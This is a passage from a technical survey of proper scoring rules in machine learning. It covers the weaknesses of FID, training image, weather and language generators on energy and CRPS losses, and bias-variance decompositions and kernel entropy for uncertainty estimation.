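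*What FID Hides* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the pixels of 512 images were adjusted, starting from noise, until their Inception means and covariances matched those of an ImageNet reference set. The resulting images were unrecognizable, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a set of real images. The KID did not reveal the problem either, with estimates of −0.00005 for the artificial images and 0.00001 for the real ones. Propriety does not prevent this, because the kernel score behind the KID is proper but not strictly proper, and because the images were fitted to the same reference set used to evaluate them. Even a strictly proper score would favour a model that had memorized the reference images over fresh real ones.

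Small differences in FID can also conflict with other measures. In *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), the generator Drifting-L has a lower FID than iMF-XL/2, 1.24 against 1.48. But when the features come from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, Drifting-L has a much higher Fréchet distance, 213 against 139. The FID gap is probably not due to chance, since *The FID Lottery* (2026) puts the hidden randomness in FID at around 1% of its value for one model. *The Fault in Our Metrics* prefers the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the other set. But if a model can produce exactly the images that occur in the real distribution, these distances shrink towards zero as the samples grow, even if the model produces far too many cats.

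Other complaints about the FID concern its purpose. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, cite work in which tuning a generator to minimize FID produced the worst individual images, as measured by a model of human preferences. Tuning to a proper score could have the same effect. If the real photographs include blurred and badly framed ones, a generator that produces only attractive images has the wrong distribution, and a proper score will penalize it. Whether that is desirable depends on what the generator is for.

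### Why researchers still report it

Users of the FID generally accept these criticisms. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) lists many of them but defends automated metrics as a reproducible baseline, often indispensable when large human studies are impractical. Chen and colleagues also say that no metric is perfect, and describe the FID as a standard tool. When everyone reports the same metric, researchers can compare new results with old ones, but only if the sample size and image processing are the same. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites a finding that differences in how software resizes images can shift the FID by several points on identical data.

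Another response is to keep the Fréchet distance but replace the features. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues found that Inception features align poorly with human judgments of modern generators, and recommended DINOv2 instead. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* combines distances from several networks, which makes the metric harder to exploit because a generator must match the feature means and covariances of all the networks at once. The Fréchet distance is still not the divergence of a proper score. A kernel score would provide such a divergence and allow unbiased estimates with the same features, but the choice of features would matter just as much. The case for the FID therefore rests mainly on convention, which is a weak reason to trust it for differences of a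 few tenths between leading generators.

### Finding the faulty part of an image

A single distance does not show what is wrong with the generated images. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* divides the distance among directions in feature space, so that the shares add up to the total. Gruber, Ziegler and Buettner (2024), in *Disentangling Mean Embeddings for Better Diagnostics of Image Generators*, instead divide a similarity measure among regions of the image. They use the cosine of the angle between the mean embeddings of the generated and real images,

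μ_P·μ_Q/(‖μ_P‖‖μ_Q‖).

As Gruber notes in his thesis, this is proportional to the expected kernel spherical score, with a factor that depends only on the target. The two therefore rank models identically.

The method compares pixels directly with a Gaussian kernel. The similarity of two images under this kernel is the product of the similarities of their pixels. Suppose two regions, such as the face and the background, vary independently in both the real and the generated images. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so every inner product in the formula splits into a factor for the face and a factor for the background. The cosine similarity of the whole image is then the product of the regions' cosine similarities. If the face scores 0.95 and the background 0.60, the whole image scores 0.57, mostly because of the background. The squared MMD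 does not factor this way, because it is a sum of three such averages.

To find suitable regions, Gruber and colleagues measure the dependence between every pair of pixels in the training images and group the pixels that depend strongly on each other. They also check that the product of the regional similarities stays close to the similarity of the whole image, because real regions are never perfectly independent.

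The experiments used about 200,000 colour photographs of celebrities' faces, at 64 by 64 pixels, and 112,120 chest X-rays, at 28 by 28. For the faces, a generative adversarial network, DCGAN, was trained from 20 random starting points on 90% of the images and evaluated on the rest. The procedure found five regions: one for the face and neck, two around the head where hair and head angle vary, and two for the background. The two background regions clearly depended on each other, but the product still matched the overall similarity closely.

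Training on the faces improved until about epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Two of the 20 runs had collapsed by epoch 41, and two more by epoch 49. The FID and KID also showed these collapses, but the regional similarities showed that the damage was worst in the face and in the background on the left.

For the X-rays, the method found six regions, which roughly separated the lungs, the abdomen, and the upper chest and background. DCGAN's performance fell sharply after about four epochs, mainly in the background. A diffusion model trained on the same images was more stable and learned most regions quickly, but took longer to learn the background. An average over the whole image would not have shown that both models had trouble with the background.

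Both data sets suit the method unusually well because the faces and chests are centred and seen from similar angles. In holiday photographs, the same pixel might show a face in one image and the sky in the next, so fixed regions would mean little. The computation needed to compare every pair of pixels also grows with the square of the number of pixels, and Gruber and colleagues expect kernels on raw pixels to become less useful at high resolution. Features from a neural network would handle larger images better, but they do not correspond to fixed regions, so they would not provide a breakdown by region.

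## Training generative models on a proper score

Developers have long trained classifiers and language models on the logarithmic score. The energy score and other kernel scores need only samples, so developers can also use them to train networks that cannot calculate the probability of their own output.

### The training loop

Suppose a network g predicts tomorrow's weather map y from today's map x. It takes x and a vector of random numbers ε as input, so each new ε gives a different forecast for the same x. One training step on the energy score works as follows.

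1. Take an input x and the outcome y that followed it.
2. Draw M independent noise vectors and compute the forecasts zᵢ = g(x,εᵢ).
3. Compute the unbiased estimate of the energy score from these forecasts and y.
4. Calculate how this loss changes with each of the network's weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.

Training repeats these steps with fresh noise and other input-outcome pairs. One outcome per input is enough, by the theorem on conditional distributions that Waghmare and Ziegel state.

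Two draws per input are also enough. The second part of the energy score is half the average distance between independent draws, and a single pair gives an unbiased estimate of that average. With M = 2 the loss is

½(‖z₁ − y‖ + ‖z₂ − y‖ − ‖z₁ − z₂‖).

The distribution of the noise does not depend on the network's weights, so the gradient of this estimate is also right on average. More draws reduce the gradient's variance without changing its average. With only one draw, the loss would be the distance from that draw to the outcome, and the network would learn to output something like the median regardless of the noise.

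The gradient pulls each forecast towards the outcome and pushes it away from the other forecast. When the outcome is a single number, the pull and the push each have a strength of one half. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the forecasts and G the true one. The outcome lies above a forecast at z with probability 1 − G(z), and the other forecast lies below it with probability F(z). The average upward force on the forecast is therefore

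½(1 − 2G(z)) + ½(2F(z) − 1) = F(z) − G(z).

If the forecasts have the right median but are too narrow, F is greater than G above the median and less than G below it, so high forecasts move up and low ones move down. The average force is zero everywhere only when F = G.

None of these steps uses a density, so the network can have almost any architecture. The loop also has only one loss to minimize, which is given by a fixed formula. A generative adversarial network (GAN) instead uses a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell generated items from real ones. GAN training can fail if either network becomes much better than the other.

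### From moment matching to engression

The first generators of this kind, called moment-matching networks, appeared in 2015 in papers by Li and colleagues and by Dziugaite and colleagues. They replaced the discriminator with the squared MMD, for a fixed kernel, between a batch of generated items and a batch of real ones. Later researchers brought back adversarial training to learn the features on which they computed such distances, according to *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (De Bortoli, Galashov and colleagues, 2025).

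Moment-matching networks learned one distribution for the whole data set. In 2016, Bouchacourt and colleagues introduced DISCO Nets, which learn a separate distribution for each input by scoring several draws against the one observed outcome, as in the loop above. In 2024, Shen and Meinshausen developed the method into a general regression tool called engression. If the chosen architecture can produce the correct conditional distributions, a network minimizes the expected loss exactly when it produces them.

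Engression produces continuous values, so it doesn't directly suit outcomes such as whether a plant species is present. If the model outputs "present" whenever the value is above zero, a small change to the value usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) solve this in *Generalized Engression Models* by adding normal noise before applying the threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, raising the value from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of "present" from 0.69 to 0.73, so the expected loss changes smoothly. Replacing the threshold with other rules produces categories, ranks or mixtures of types, and the loss is still the energy score.

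They tested the method on a survey of 242 species in arctic vegetation, with 600 plots for training and 600 for testing. The species can occur in 2²⁴² possible combinations, too many to treat each as a class. The method matched or beat specialised statistical models at predicting which species occur together, and it took seconds to fit, while those models took minutes to hours.

### Diffusion in fewer steps

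A standard diffusion model learns to predict the average of the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, predicts this average, uses it to construct a slightly less noisy image, and repeats. The average is a poor substitute for an actual image when the steps are large. Suppose every clean image is either entirely black or entirely white, with equal probability. The average for pure noise is then grey, so a model that generates an image in one step always produces grey. With many small steps, the image gradually leans towards black or white, and the predicted average follows.

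De Bortoli and colleagues instead train the denoiser to sample from the distribution of clean images. Their network takes a noisy image, its noise level and an additional noise vector. The energy score then compares several of the network's outputs with the true clean image. In the example, the network would output black half the time and white half the time, so one step would be enough. Averaging many outputs recovers the mean, and Tweedie's formula then gives the gradient that a standard diffusion model learns. Leban extends this conversion of samples into gradients to cover other types of noise.

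Their loss has two adjustable settings, the exponent β of the distance and a weight λ on the term that pushes draws apart. The energy score has λ = 1 and β below 2. Setting λ = 0 and β = 2 gives the usual squared error. As with the CRPS, reducing this weight makes the predictions too narrow. De Bortoli and colleagues show that if the true distribution is normal, the best normal prediction has the right mean, but its variance is too small by a factor of

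2λ^(−2/(2 − β)) − 1.

With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the predicted variance is one seventh of the true one.

They trained image generators on four data sets and measured quality by the FID, where lower is better. With few steps, the energy score gave a lower FID than standard diffusion, by a factor of about three for models that received a class label or similar input and about 1.5 for models without one. With many steps, standard diffusion was best and the strictly proper loss did worse, perhaps because small errors in each sampled image accumulate. Intermediate values of λ held up better as the number of steps increased. Results were similar on ten robot manipulation tasks, in which the model generated eight actions at a time. Positive values of λ worked best with 2 or 16 steps, and λ = 0 worked best with 50.

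The best setting for many steps was therefore not strictly proper. This can happen because a proper loss ensures only that a perfect denoiser would score best, and these denoisers were imperfect. The comparison also can't show which model came closer to the true distribution, because the FID is not the divergence of a proper score. De Bortoli and colleagues chose β using the FID, which slightly favours their method.

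### Weather models

The first machine-learning weather models that rivalled physical simulations minimized squared error, and their maps became blurred at longer lead times. The blurring follows from the loss. If a model draws a forecast at random, its expected squared error is

(error of the mean)² + variance of the forecasts + variance of the outcome.

The middle term penalizes any spread in the forecasts, even when the real weather is just as uncertain. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (Brolly, 2026) analyses how this affects simulations that are too coarse to include small eddies and need a learned correction for them. At long lead times, the best prediction under squared error is the long-run average, which has no variation. The same correction applies at every time step, so it damps the whole simulation. The energy score does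 not have this penalty. In a simplified model of atmospheric and ocean turbulence, deterministic corrections trained over many time steps lost variability as predicted, and those trained on single steps often made the simulation unstable. Random corrections trained over many steps on the energy score gave good forecasts and realistic long-term statistics.

In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe a global forecasting model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained on the CRPS. The model makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, each with its own noise, and the loss averages the CRPS over locations and variables. They found that if all draws but one equal the outcome exactly, the remaining draw can take any value without changing the unbiased estimate of the CRPS. Such ties are more likely because training rounds numbers to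 low precision. Their "almost fair" loss therefore combines 95% of the unbiased formula with 5% of the plain one, which introduces a small bias. The best normal forecast, by the formula for λ above, has a standard deviation about 5% too small with two draws and 2% too small with four.

ECMWF compared the learned model with its own physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each for every starting time from February to September 2024. The learned model's errors were 5–20% smaller for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, although the physical model's grid is about three times as fine. The learned model did worse in the stratosphere, which had little weight in the loss. Outside the tropics, its forecasts were too spread out for some variables. Lang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the starting states, which came from the physical system and include deliberately enlarged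 differences.

Google DeepMind's functional generative networks (FGN) also use the CRPS, with two draws per input. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compared FGN with GenCast, the company's earlier diffusion model, on the weather of 2023. FGN's CRPS was lower for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and 6.5% lower on average. FGN predicted the paths of tropical cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead. It also produced a 15-day forecast eight times faster, because it needs one pass through the network per time step, while a diffusion model needs many. FGN combines four networks, each about three times the size of GenCast, but a single smaller network still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

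Both weather models average the CRPS over locations and variables, so their loss does not measure how the values vary together and is not strictly proper for the whole map. Yet FGN also beat GenCast by 8.7% on regional averages, and forecasting those well requires realistic dependence between neighbouring places.

Alet and colleagues conjecture that the explanation lies in the architecture. A single vector of 32 random numbers affects the whole network and produces all the variation in a map of 87 million values. A network with so few random inputs cannot easily vary each location on its own, so the simplest way to get every location right may be to learn how they vary together. Such a model could not be trained on the logarithmic score, because its forecasts lie on a 32-dimensional surface and have no density in the full space.

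FGN's forecasts sometimes show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid, possibly because 32 numbers constrain neighbouring locations too tightly. The researchers retrained one of the networks from a different random start after validation showed that its forecasts were unstable.

### Language models that output vectors

The language model CALM generates vectors without giving their probabilities, so Shao and colleagues train it on the energy score. The method came from image generation. *Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025) used it, with two draws per vector, to train a model that generates each part of an image in a single pass.

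In CALM, a separate network first compresses each group of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which it can recover over 99.9% of the tokens. A Transformer reads the preceding text, and a small output network combines the result with random noise to produce the next vector. The loss uses eight vectors drawn this way. The compressing network gives a normal distribution of vectors for each group of tokens instead of a single vector, so Shao and colleagues also draw 100 target vectors from that distribution. These target draws make the loss less noisy and add almost no computation.

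Two alternatives to this output network refine each vector over several steps, one using diffusion and the other flow matching, a related method. Flow matching learned faster at first, but the energy score gave the best final BrierLM. Diffusion was clearly worse, even with 100 steps per vector.

CALM is worthwhile only when each vector represents several tokens. With one token per vector, it needed more computation than a standard Transformer and performed worse, so predicting vectors is harder than predicting a probability for each token. With four tokens per vector, the reduction in steps outweighed this disadvantage. With eight, quality fell noticeably, possibly because the model was too small.

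Generation is also harder without probabilities. Users often want to make a model's likely outputs even more likely, which is easy when the probabilities are available. A model that only produces samples can generate outputs in proportion to their squared probabilities by drawing two at a time and keeping the result only if they are identical, but it may have to discard many pairs. Shao and colleagues discard fewer samples by looking for matches within a large batch, but this only approximates the target distribution.

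### Draws and noise

The number of draws varies between these systems, and each additional draw costs another pass through at least part of the network.

| System | What the loss scores | Draws per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | Each weather variable at each location | 2 |
| AIFS-CRPS | Each weather variable at each location | 2 or 4 |
| CALM | A vector standing for several tokens | 8 |
| Distributional diffusion for robots | Eight successive actions | 16 |

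CALM can use eight draws because only the output network, about a tenth of the model, has to run again for each additional draw. FGN's noise affects the whole network, so every draw needs a full pass.

More draws cannot remove the randomness of the outcome, and the gradient of the energy score is also less informative when outcomes have many coordinates. Suppose each forecast and the outcome are vectors of 10,000 independent standard normal values. The distance between any two of these vectors is close to 141 and varies by only about 1. With two draws, z₁ is pulled towards y and pushed away from z₂ with equal strength, which moves it roughly in the direction of y − z₂, wherever z₁ is. On average this corrects the mean of the forecasts, but the model has to learn everything else about the distribution from small differences between nearly equal distances.

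The choice of what to score also affects the noise in the estimates. De Bortoli and colleagues considered scoring the clean and noisy images as a pair, instead of scoring the clean image given the noisy one. They calculated that, for normally distributed data, scoring the pair would make the estimate of the term that pushes draws apart relatively noisier over a wide range of settings.

### Adding a second score

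A strictly proper score remains strictly proper if we add a positive multiple of any other proper score with finite expected losses. Every wrong forecast has a higher expected loss than the true distribution under the first score and at least as high an expected loss under the second, so the sum of the two is also higher. Researchers can therefore add another proper score where the energy score gives too weak a training signal, without changing which distribution is optimal.

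Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues (2026), in *MUNDO*, use this to reconstruct detailed records from coarse ones, such as hourly weather from daily averages. Many hourly sequences have the same average, so their network generates samples, each in a single pass. A simple correction then makes every sample match the observed average exactly. For example, if the observed average is 6 and the network proposes 3, 5 and 7, the correction adds 1 to each value.

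The method generally did better than alternatives based on flow matching, but in some systems the energy score alone produced too much fine-scale variation. One remedy adds a penalty on the differences between nearby points. The penalty is the squared error between the average size of these differences in the samples and their size in the real record. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and the combined loss is still strictly proper.

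The second score can also represent a decision. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) adds the loss from choosing the best action according to the forecast. Like the road crew's loss from salting, this loss is proper but not strictly proper. As with the tailored losses of Buja and colleagues, adding it matters only because the model is imperfect, and it steers the errors away from cases where they lead to large losses.

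In an artificial test, outcomes clustered around 0 and 2.5, and only the upper cluster was dangerous. A diffusion model trained on the energy score alone gave the dangerous cluster too little probability. Putting 95% of the weight on the decision cost largely corrected this. With 100%, the chosen actions were still good, but the predicted distribution degenerated because training no longer constrained the parts of it that did not affect the decision. Wind turbines shut down in very strong winds, which drops their output from its maximum to zero. In a test on wind power, the improvement was concentrated in these rare and costly cases. In a test on protecting crops from frost, the model became better at predicting the cost of its decisions.

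The decision term is slightly biased because the model computes the action from a finite number of draws, M. If decisions are scored by the squared difference between action and outcome, the best action is the average of the draws, and its expected squared error includes the variance of the forecasts divided by M. With ten draws, this adds a tenth of the variance to the loss, which favours forecasts that are too narrow. Raeth and Ludwig show that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and found it small in their experiments.

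## Measuring uncertainty with a bias-variance decomposition

Proper scores can also measure how uncertain a model is before anyone knows the outcome. Two people may both say that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, one after a thousand tosses and the other without having seen the coin. The next toss is equally random for both, but only the second person would learn much about the coin from more tosses. Researchers call the randomness of the outcome aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance about its probabilities epistemic uncertainty. Gruber links both to terms in the expected score: the entropy of the true distribution measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the model's predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

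### Noise, variance and bias in a coin toss

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p, and a forecaster who does not know p reports the share of heads in n tosses. Over all the tosses she might see, her report averages p and has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Her expected Brier loss on the next toss is therefore

p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/n.

The first term is noise in the outcome and the second is her ignorance. If p = 0.6, the noise is 0.24 and the variance after ten tosses is 0.024. After a thousand tosses, the variance is only 0.00024, but the noise is still 0.24.

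If her reports are wrong on average, the expected loss has a third term, the squared bias. Suppose she distrusts small samples and reports the midpoint between the share of heads and one half. Her average report is then 0.55, so the squared bias is 0.0025. But her reports vary half as much, so with ten tosses the variance falls to 0.006. Her expected loss is 0.2485, compared with 0.264 if she reports the share of heads itself.

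### Which average to take

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended this split to strictly proper scores in general, under mild conditions:

expected score = entropy of the truth + bias + variance.

We can picture the decomposition using the tangent planes from the finite theory. For a fixed forecast P, the expected score S(P,Q) is a plane in Q that touches the entropy H at P. Random training data and random starting weights make P random, so the expected loss is an average of such planes. This average is also a plane, and it never falls below H. If we lower this plane until it first touches H, at a point P̄, the distance we lowered it is the variance, and the gap that remains at the truth Q is the bias, d(P̄,Q). The variance is therefore the smallest average divergence the predictions can have from any single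 distribution, and it does not depend on the truth.

The central prediction P̄ is usually not the plain average of the predictions. The slope of the average plane is the average of the slopes, so P̄ is the point where H has that slope. With two outcomes, the Brier entropy has slope 1 − 2p, so averaging the slopes is the same as averaging the probabilities. The logarithmic entropy has slope −log(p/(1 − p)), so for the logarithmic score we average the logits. With more classes, this means averaging a network's raw outputs before the softmax function. With densities, it means averaging the log densities and rescaling the result to integrate to 1.

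For example, two models in an ensemble might assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to an event whose true probability is 0.6. Their logits are 2.20 and 0, which average to 1.10, corresponding to a probability of 0.75.

| Score | Central prediction | Entropy of the truth | Bias | Variance | Average expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.75 | 0.673 | 0.054 | 0.112 | 0.839 |
| Brier | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.290 |

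If we used the average probability, 0.70, with the logarithmic score, the part left after subtracting the entropy and the bias would be 0.143. If the true probability were 0.9, it would be 0.068. The "variance" of the same two predictions would thus depend on the true probability, which nobody knows when making a forecast. With the average logit, the variance is 0.112 in both cases.

### Bregman information

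The variance term has a general formula. For a convex function φ and a random quantity X, the Bregman information is

B(X) = E[φ(X)] − φ(E[X]).

By Jensen's inequality, this gap is never negative. If φ(x) = x², the gap is the ordinary variance. For the logarithmic score with two outcomes, X is the logit and φ is the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), the conjugate of the negative entropy. In the example, softplus averages 1.498 over the two logits and equals 1.386 at their mean, so the variance is 0.112. With more classes, φ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw outputs, so there is no need to convert them to probabilities first. A variance estimate from a few ensemble members tends to be too low.

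Bregman information also gives a confidence region for a prediction. By Markov's inequality, the divergence between a prediction and its average exceeds 20 times the Bregman information at most 5% of the time. This region is conservative. For a normally distributed quantity, it extends 4.5 standard deviations to each side, when 2 would be enough.

Replacing a single model with an ensemble that averages logits lowers the variance without changing the bias. In the example, with a true probability of 0.6, averaging the logits gives a forecast of 0.75, which has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.727, compared with an average of 0.839 for the two models. Averaging the probabilities instead can do better because it also changes the bias. Here it reduces the loss to 0.696, but if the true probability were 0.9, averaging the logits would be better.

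Bregman information obeys a version of the law of total variance, so we can split it into one part from the training data and another from the random starting weights. A deep ensemble, which trains the same network several times on the same data from different starting weights, directly estimates only the second part. In small simulations with 64 training sets, Gruber and Buettner found that deep ensembles still gave a usable approximation of the full variance.

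### Rejecting corrupted images

They then tested whether Bregman information can identify images that a classifier is likely to misclassify. The images came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and from versions of both with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions at five levels of severity. A single network classified every image. They estimated the Bregman information from either an ensemble of ten networks or twenty altered copies of the image. The method rejected an image if its Bregman information was above a threshold set on clean validation images. The baseline was the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its chosen class.

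Matching the accuracy on clean validation images for severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images required a threshold strict enough to reject about 7% of clean images with Bregman information, and about 14% with confidence. On ImageNet, strict thresholds on Bregman information kept accuracy stable across types and levels of corruption, while confidence became less reliable as the corruption got worse. The comparison somewhat favours Bregman information because it needs ten networks or twenty passes through one, while confidence needs a single pass. Gruber and Buettner left a comparison with the best existing detection methods to later work.

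### The version for kernel scores

The general formula requires the model's probabilities or densities. For models that only produce samples, Gruber and Buettner (2023), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, derived a version for kernel scores:

E[S(P,y)] = −‖μ_Q‖² + ‖E[μ_P] − μ_Q‖² + E‖μ_P − E[μ_P]‖².

The terms are again the entropy of the truth, the bias and the variance. The bias and variance are squared distances between mean embeddings. If we add k(y,y) to the score, the entropy becomes the average squared distance between an outcome's features and μ_Q. The slope of a kernel score's entropy is linear in the prediction, so the central prediction is the mixture of the predicted distributions.

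If an ensemble mixes the samples of n models, its variance is

(1/n) × variance of one model + ((n − 1)/n) × covariance between two models.

The covariance is the average inner product of two models' deviations from the mean embedding. It is zero for independent models, so mixing n of them divides the variance by n. Mixing models that make the same errors reduces the variance less. Gruber and Buettner considered an ensemble that takes little extra compute, made of versions of one image generator saved at successive points in its training. The variance was 0.0052 and the covariance 0.0049, so even an unlimited number of saved versions would reduce the loss by only 0.0003.

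We can estimate the variance from samples alone, as the average similarity between samples from the same model minus the average similarity between samples from different models. Suppose one model always answers a question with "Paris" and another always answers "Lyon", and the kernel gives identical answers a similarity of 1 and these two answers a similarity of 0.2. The estimated variance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, even though each model appears certain. Gruber and Buettner recommend using at least ten models and ten samples from each. To estimate the bias and the entropy of the truth separately, we need at least two real outcomes, as we do for the squared MMD.

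Training ten generative models often takes too much compute. The alternative is to use the kernel entropy of a single model's predictions, −‖μ_P‖², which is minus the average similarity between two of the model's samples. It is high when the samples differ a lot.

### Handwritten digits and speech

Gruber and Buettner tested these quantities on InfiMNIST, a task with a known truth. InfiMNIST produces an unlimited supply of distorted handwritten digits, so they could draw 20 training sets of 60,000 images and train a diffusion model on each. The bias settled after about 10 passes through the data and the variance after about 20. Neither rose again before training ended at 40 passes, so the models did not overfit.

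Across the ten digits, the variance had a correlation of about 0.95 with the squared MMD between generated and real images. The correlation did not weaken when the models came from a deep ensemble trained on only one data set, which is the case that matters in practice. The kernel entropy of a single model correlated about as strongly with the kernel score, but much less with the squared MMD. The correlation with the kernel score is less impressive than it looks, because the expected kernel score includes the entropy of the true distribution, which a good model's own entropy nearly equals. The two will therefore correlate whenever some digits are more varied than others.

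Another experiment showed a weakness of variance as a measure of uncertainty. When the training sets contained only about 60 images of the digit 0 instead of about 6,000, the models stopped producing proper zeros after about five passes. The bias rose, but the variance kept falling because all the models failed in the same way. With equally few images of 2 or 3, the models did not collapse, though the bias was still higher than usual.

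For speech, they trained an ensemble of Glow-TTS models on LJSpeech, a set of 13,100 recordings of one woman reading aloud. Each model generated ten recordings of each of 100 test sentences. After training had converged, kernel entropy and the kernel score were again very strongly correlated, but negatively. The model's recordings varied least on the sentences it fitted worst, so anyone who treated low entropy as a sign of quality would have trusted the wrong recordings. For a new task, held-out data is needed to determine whether the correlation is positive or negative.

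### Kernel entropy for language models

When a language model is uncertain, it often gives a different answer each time. Kernel entropy measures this variation by sampling several answers, converting each into a vector with a text-embedding model, and taking the negative of the vectors' average pairwise similarity. For example, three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have a kernel entropy of −0.5. The method uses only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose probabilities are secret.

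Gruber and Buettner tested it on OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, using two question-answering data sets. They took 7,983 questions from CoQA, with 20 sampled answers each, and 17,943 from TriviaQA, with 10 each. They counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. Earlier researchers had found that this rule agreed with human judges 89% of the time on CoQA and 96% on TriviaQA. They measured success by the AUROC (0.5 for random guessing), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

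There were five baselines. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of the answers' tokens, and a second version corrects for length. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. Lexical similarity compares the answers' wording, and p(True) is based on prompting the model to judge whether its answer is correct. Kernel entropy with text embeddings had the highest AUROC for almost every model size on both data sets.

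A version without embeddings counts the pairs of adjacent tokens that two answers share. It did worse than the version with embeddings, but in 11 of 12 cases it beat lexical similarity, the only baseline that also needs only the text.

| OPT model | TriviaQA, kernel entropy from token pairs | TriviaQA, lexical similarity | CoQA, kernel entropy from token pairs | CoQA, lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
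| 125 million | 0.520 | 0.582 | 0.593 | 0.535 |
| 350 million | 0.602 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.591 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.629 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.700 | 0.618 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.638 |
| 13 billion | 0.692 | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.641 |

The choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice of kernel. Gaussian, polynomial and cosine kernels gave nearly the same results. Two embedding models did better on TriviaQA, probably because their training data included TriviaQA's training questions. Sampling more answers steadily improved the AUROC.

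The OPT models date from 2022 and are far weaker than today's models. The evidence on newer models mostly concerns related measures. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a measure based on pairwise similarities outperformed semantic entropy on Phi-3 and Llama 3. They argue that grouping answers becomes less useful as the answers get longer, because it ignores how similar answers are within and between groups. This supports the idea behind kernel entropy without testing it directly.

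*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates the von Neumann entropy, which is the entropy of the kernel log score. With GPT-4.1, its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.77 on four data sets, and higher than that of semantic entropy on three of them. With Llama 4 Maverick, it was higher on two of three data sets, but on the third it was 0.48, no better than guessing. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), semantic entropy reached 0.81 on Llama 3.1, 0.80 on Gemma 3 and 0.77 on Qwen 2.5. These values fell to 0.79, 0.71 and 0.71 when the tests combined several sources of uncertainty. Even these models are well behind the current frontier, and *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026), published in October, reports results for the much older Falcon-7B and Llama 2. Kernel entropy has therefore been shown to outperform its rivals only on small, old models.

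### Uncertainty measures for regression

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) derived uncertainty measures for models that predict a normal distribution. Since the true distribution is unknown, they treated each ensemble member's prediction in turn as the true distribution. The average expected score over all pairs of members measures total uncertainty. It is the sum of the members' average entropy, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the average divergence between members, which measures epistemic uncertainty.

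For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the entropy is σ² under squared error, σ/√π under the CRPS and log σ plus a constant under the logarithmic score. All three rise with σ, so they rank single normal forecasts in the same order. The divergences can differ on which input has the higher epistemic uncertainty. In the table, the two ensemble members have the same mean but different spreads for input A, and the same spread but different means for input B.

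| Score | Input A: both means 0, standard deviations 1 and 3 | Input B: means 0 and 1, both standard deviations 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0.50 |
| CRPS | 0.133 | 0.135 |
| Logarithmic | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Squared error assigns input A zero epistemic uncertainty because it compares only means. The logarithmic score assigns input A more than three times the epistemic uncertainty it assigns input B. Under the CRPS, the two values are almost equal.

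Fishkov and colleagues tested the measures on two tasks with deep ensembles, among others. In one, selective prediction, the model declines to predict where its uncertainty is high. A lower rejection score means it avoids more of its large errors. In the other, a network trained to read four-digit numbers from images had to recognise when an image was of an unfamiliar kind.

| Score | Selective prediction (lower is better), total | Selective prediction, epistemic | Unfamiliar images (AUROC), total | Unfamiliar images, epistemic |
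|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.318 | 0.339 | 0.794 | 0.825 |
| Logarithmic | 0.323 | 0.397 | 0.802 | 0.827 |
| Squared error | 0.320 | 0.325 | 0.792 | 0.820 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 | 0.514 | 0.800 | 0.816 |

Total uncertainty predicted large errors better, which makes sense because noise also causes errors. Epistemic uncertainty worked better for recognising unfamiliar images. The aleatoric measure did worse than the total in both tasks, at about 0.36 and 0.71 under every scoring rule. In a third task, the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next. Epistemic measures again tended to do best, and total uncertainty under the quadratic score did worse than choosing at random.

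### What entropy and variance leave out

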